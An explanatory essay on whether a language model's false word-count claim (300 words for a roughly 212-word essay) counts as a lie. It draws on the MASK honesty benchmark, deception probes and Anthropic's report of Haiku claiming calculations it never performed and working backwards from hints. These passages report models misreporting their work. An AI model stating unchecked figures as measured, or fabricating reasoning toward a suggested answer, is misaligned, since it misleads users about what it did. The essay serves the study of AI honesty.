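A lie is usually understood as a statement that the speaker believes is false, made to get someone else to believe it. The MASK benchmark, released in 2025, tests for something close to this. It establishes what a model believes by using neutral questions, then gives the model a reason to say otherwise. MASK counts a statement as a lie if it contradicts the model's belief, whether or not the belief is true. A mistaken model that gives the same wrong answer both times is therefore not counted as lying.

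Researchers train deception probes to distinguish honest from dishonest statements using a model's activations. They may produce the dishonest statements by instructing the model to lie. These probes can fail in the way Herrmann and Levinstein describe, by learning some other feature that separates the training examples, such as the instruction itself.

MASK measures the belief through the model's own answers, so the belief is by definition one the model can express, whereas a count probe measures what a researcher can extract. A deception probe is trained on contrasting cases in which the model does and doesn't state what it holds to be true. A count probe is trained only on true counts, so it has no information about dishonesty. If the model states 300, the probe would give the same reading of 212 whether the model was deceiving the user or had never compared the two numbers.

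Adapting the approach of MASK to word counts would require a reason to misstate the length. Researchers could keep the essay and the original request fixed and add one of two messages at the end:

| Message after the essay | What the model stands to gain from claiming 300 |
|---|---|
| "State the word count. I asked for 300 words, but any length is fine." | Nothing |
| "State the word count. I asked for 300 words and will reject anything shorter." | Acceptance of the essay |

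Both messages contain the number 300, so a model that copies it should claim 300 in both cases. Attention is causal, so the activations over the essay also stay the same. If the model answered "about 210" to the first message and "300" to the second, its claim would depend on what it stood to gain. That would be much better evidence of a lie than a probe reading. Researchers would still have to repeat the test with many wordings, because the word "reject" could influence the answer for other reasons.

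### Three readings of the false claim

There are three possible explanations for the claim of 300 words. The model may have had no usable count when it made the claim, it may have repeated the requested length without checking, or it may have had the count and overridden it. The table compares these explanations with the four conditions.

| Reading | Count present | Used for something | Available to the claim | Claim made despite it |
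|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count unavailable | Perhaps, in a form the claim can't draw on | Perhaps | No | No |
| Request repeated without checking | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, but not consulted | No |
| Count overridden | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A probe output of 212 is compatible with every row. It rules out only the version of the first reading in which the activations contain no count.

The best evidence that the count is unavailable to a model would be that it can't give a reasonable length under any ordinary prompt, including prompts that contain no target and don't reward a particular answer. Zhang and colleagues think the count is unavailable, but they rely on counts that the models stated while the request was still in context, so the models may have just repeated the requested length. Xiao and colleagues removed the target and the models still made errors, which suggests that at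 least part of the problem is the count itself.

If a model repeats the requested length without checking, its claimed length should follow the request regardless of the text's actual length, as the claims of GLM-4-9B-Chat nearly did. Telling the model to check should also help, provided a usable count exists. But a correct answer after such an instruction doesn't prove that the count was ready earlier, because the model can attend to the whole essay and may have worked out the number only when asked.

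To support the third reading, researchers would have to show that the count affected the computation behind the claim but was overridden. For instance, they might find that the correct number is the strongest candidate in the middle layers, and that removing whatever displaces it restores the correct claim. The closest example is in Qwen2.5-32B, where late layers displace the correct second digit of a list count.

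Hardly anyone would call it a lie when a model answers 12 for 11 items. The model gains nothing from the error, makes the same kind of error under different wordings of the question, and answers correctly if it lists the items first. Ait Hou and colleagues compare the errors to a bias in what the model outputs. An override can therefore be purely mechanical, with a preference for certain numbers outweighing the count. A deceptive override would have to respond to the shortfall itself. The model would need an internal signal that the text is too short, and this signal would have to make the claim of 300 more likely. Removing that signal should then lead the model to state about 212 or report the shortfall.

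No published result shows such a signal for length. On present evidence, the second reading is the most plausible when a model states a length without first writing out a count, because it can copy 300 but would have to work out 212. If a model counts 212 words in its written reasoning and then claims 300 in its reply, the reasoning shows, without a probe, that it had the right number.

### Asserting without checking

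A claim can be dishonest without being a lie. Anthropic's study gives an example similar to the false word count. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Haiku sometimes claimed to have calculated it, but the researchers found no trace of a calculation in the activations. Their tools capture only part of the computation, so they may have missed it. Anthropic calls this bullshitting, a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that means giving an answer without caring whether it is true, whereas a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it.

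In another version of the task, the prompt included a hint about the answer. The model then worked backwards, inventing intermediate steps that led to the suggested number. When the hint was changed, the reasoning ended at the new number. A requested length could act like this hint, with the model reaching that number because the prompt supplied it.

A reader will take the closing line "300 words" as the result of a count, because it gives an exact figure for a finished text. If the model only repeated the number in the request, the line misrepresents where the figure came from, even if the essay happens to have exactly 300 words. A figure that is correct by luck gives the reader no more reason to trust the next one. "I aimed for 300 words but haven't counted them" would be honest whether or not the figure is right.

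The standard of honesty used here can apply to what a system does, so it does not require settling whether models have beliefs, which is unclear. A thermometer painted to show 20° gives a misleading reading regardless of whether it has beliefs. Unlike a thermometer, a language model can also generate an explanation of how it arrived at a figure, and developers can train it to do so. Researchers can test whether its statements depend on the things they describe.

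### Responsibility for a number the system holds

A further objection to all these distinctions is that if the right number is somewhere inside the system, the system should report it, and it makes no difference to the user which layer failed to pass it on. Similarly, a company that delivers 212 bricks and bills the customer for 300 is responsible for the error, even if the warehouse had the right figure and the billing office never asked for it.

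This is a good argument about responsibility, and it applies to the developers who build and sell the model, but it doesn't depend on the internal count. The company would be just as responsible if the warehouse had kept no record, because it could have counted the bricks before sending the invoice. A few lines of code can count the words of an essay just as easily. A user is entitled to an accurate word count, or to none, whether or not a probe can find 212 in the activations.

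Responsibility doesn't establish knowledge either. The company may be at fault even if nobody there knew the invoice was wrong. The error would be a lie only if someone knew and sent the invoice anyway. If every readable number counted as something the system knew, a model would also be lying whenever it failed to mention its token position, which researchers can also read from many models.

The internal count does affect the remedy. If the count is missing, the model has to learn to count or use a program that does. If the count is present but the model's claim about length isn't based on it, training can try to make the claim depend on the count. If the model overrides an accurate count because a shortfall would look bad, better counting won't help, since the incentive to give the wrong number would remain.
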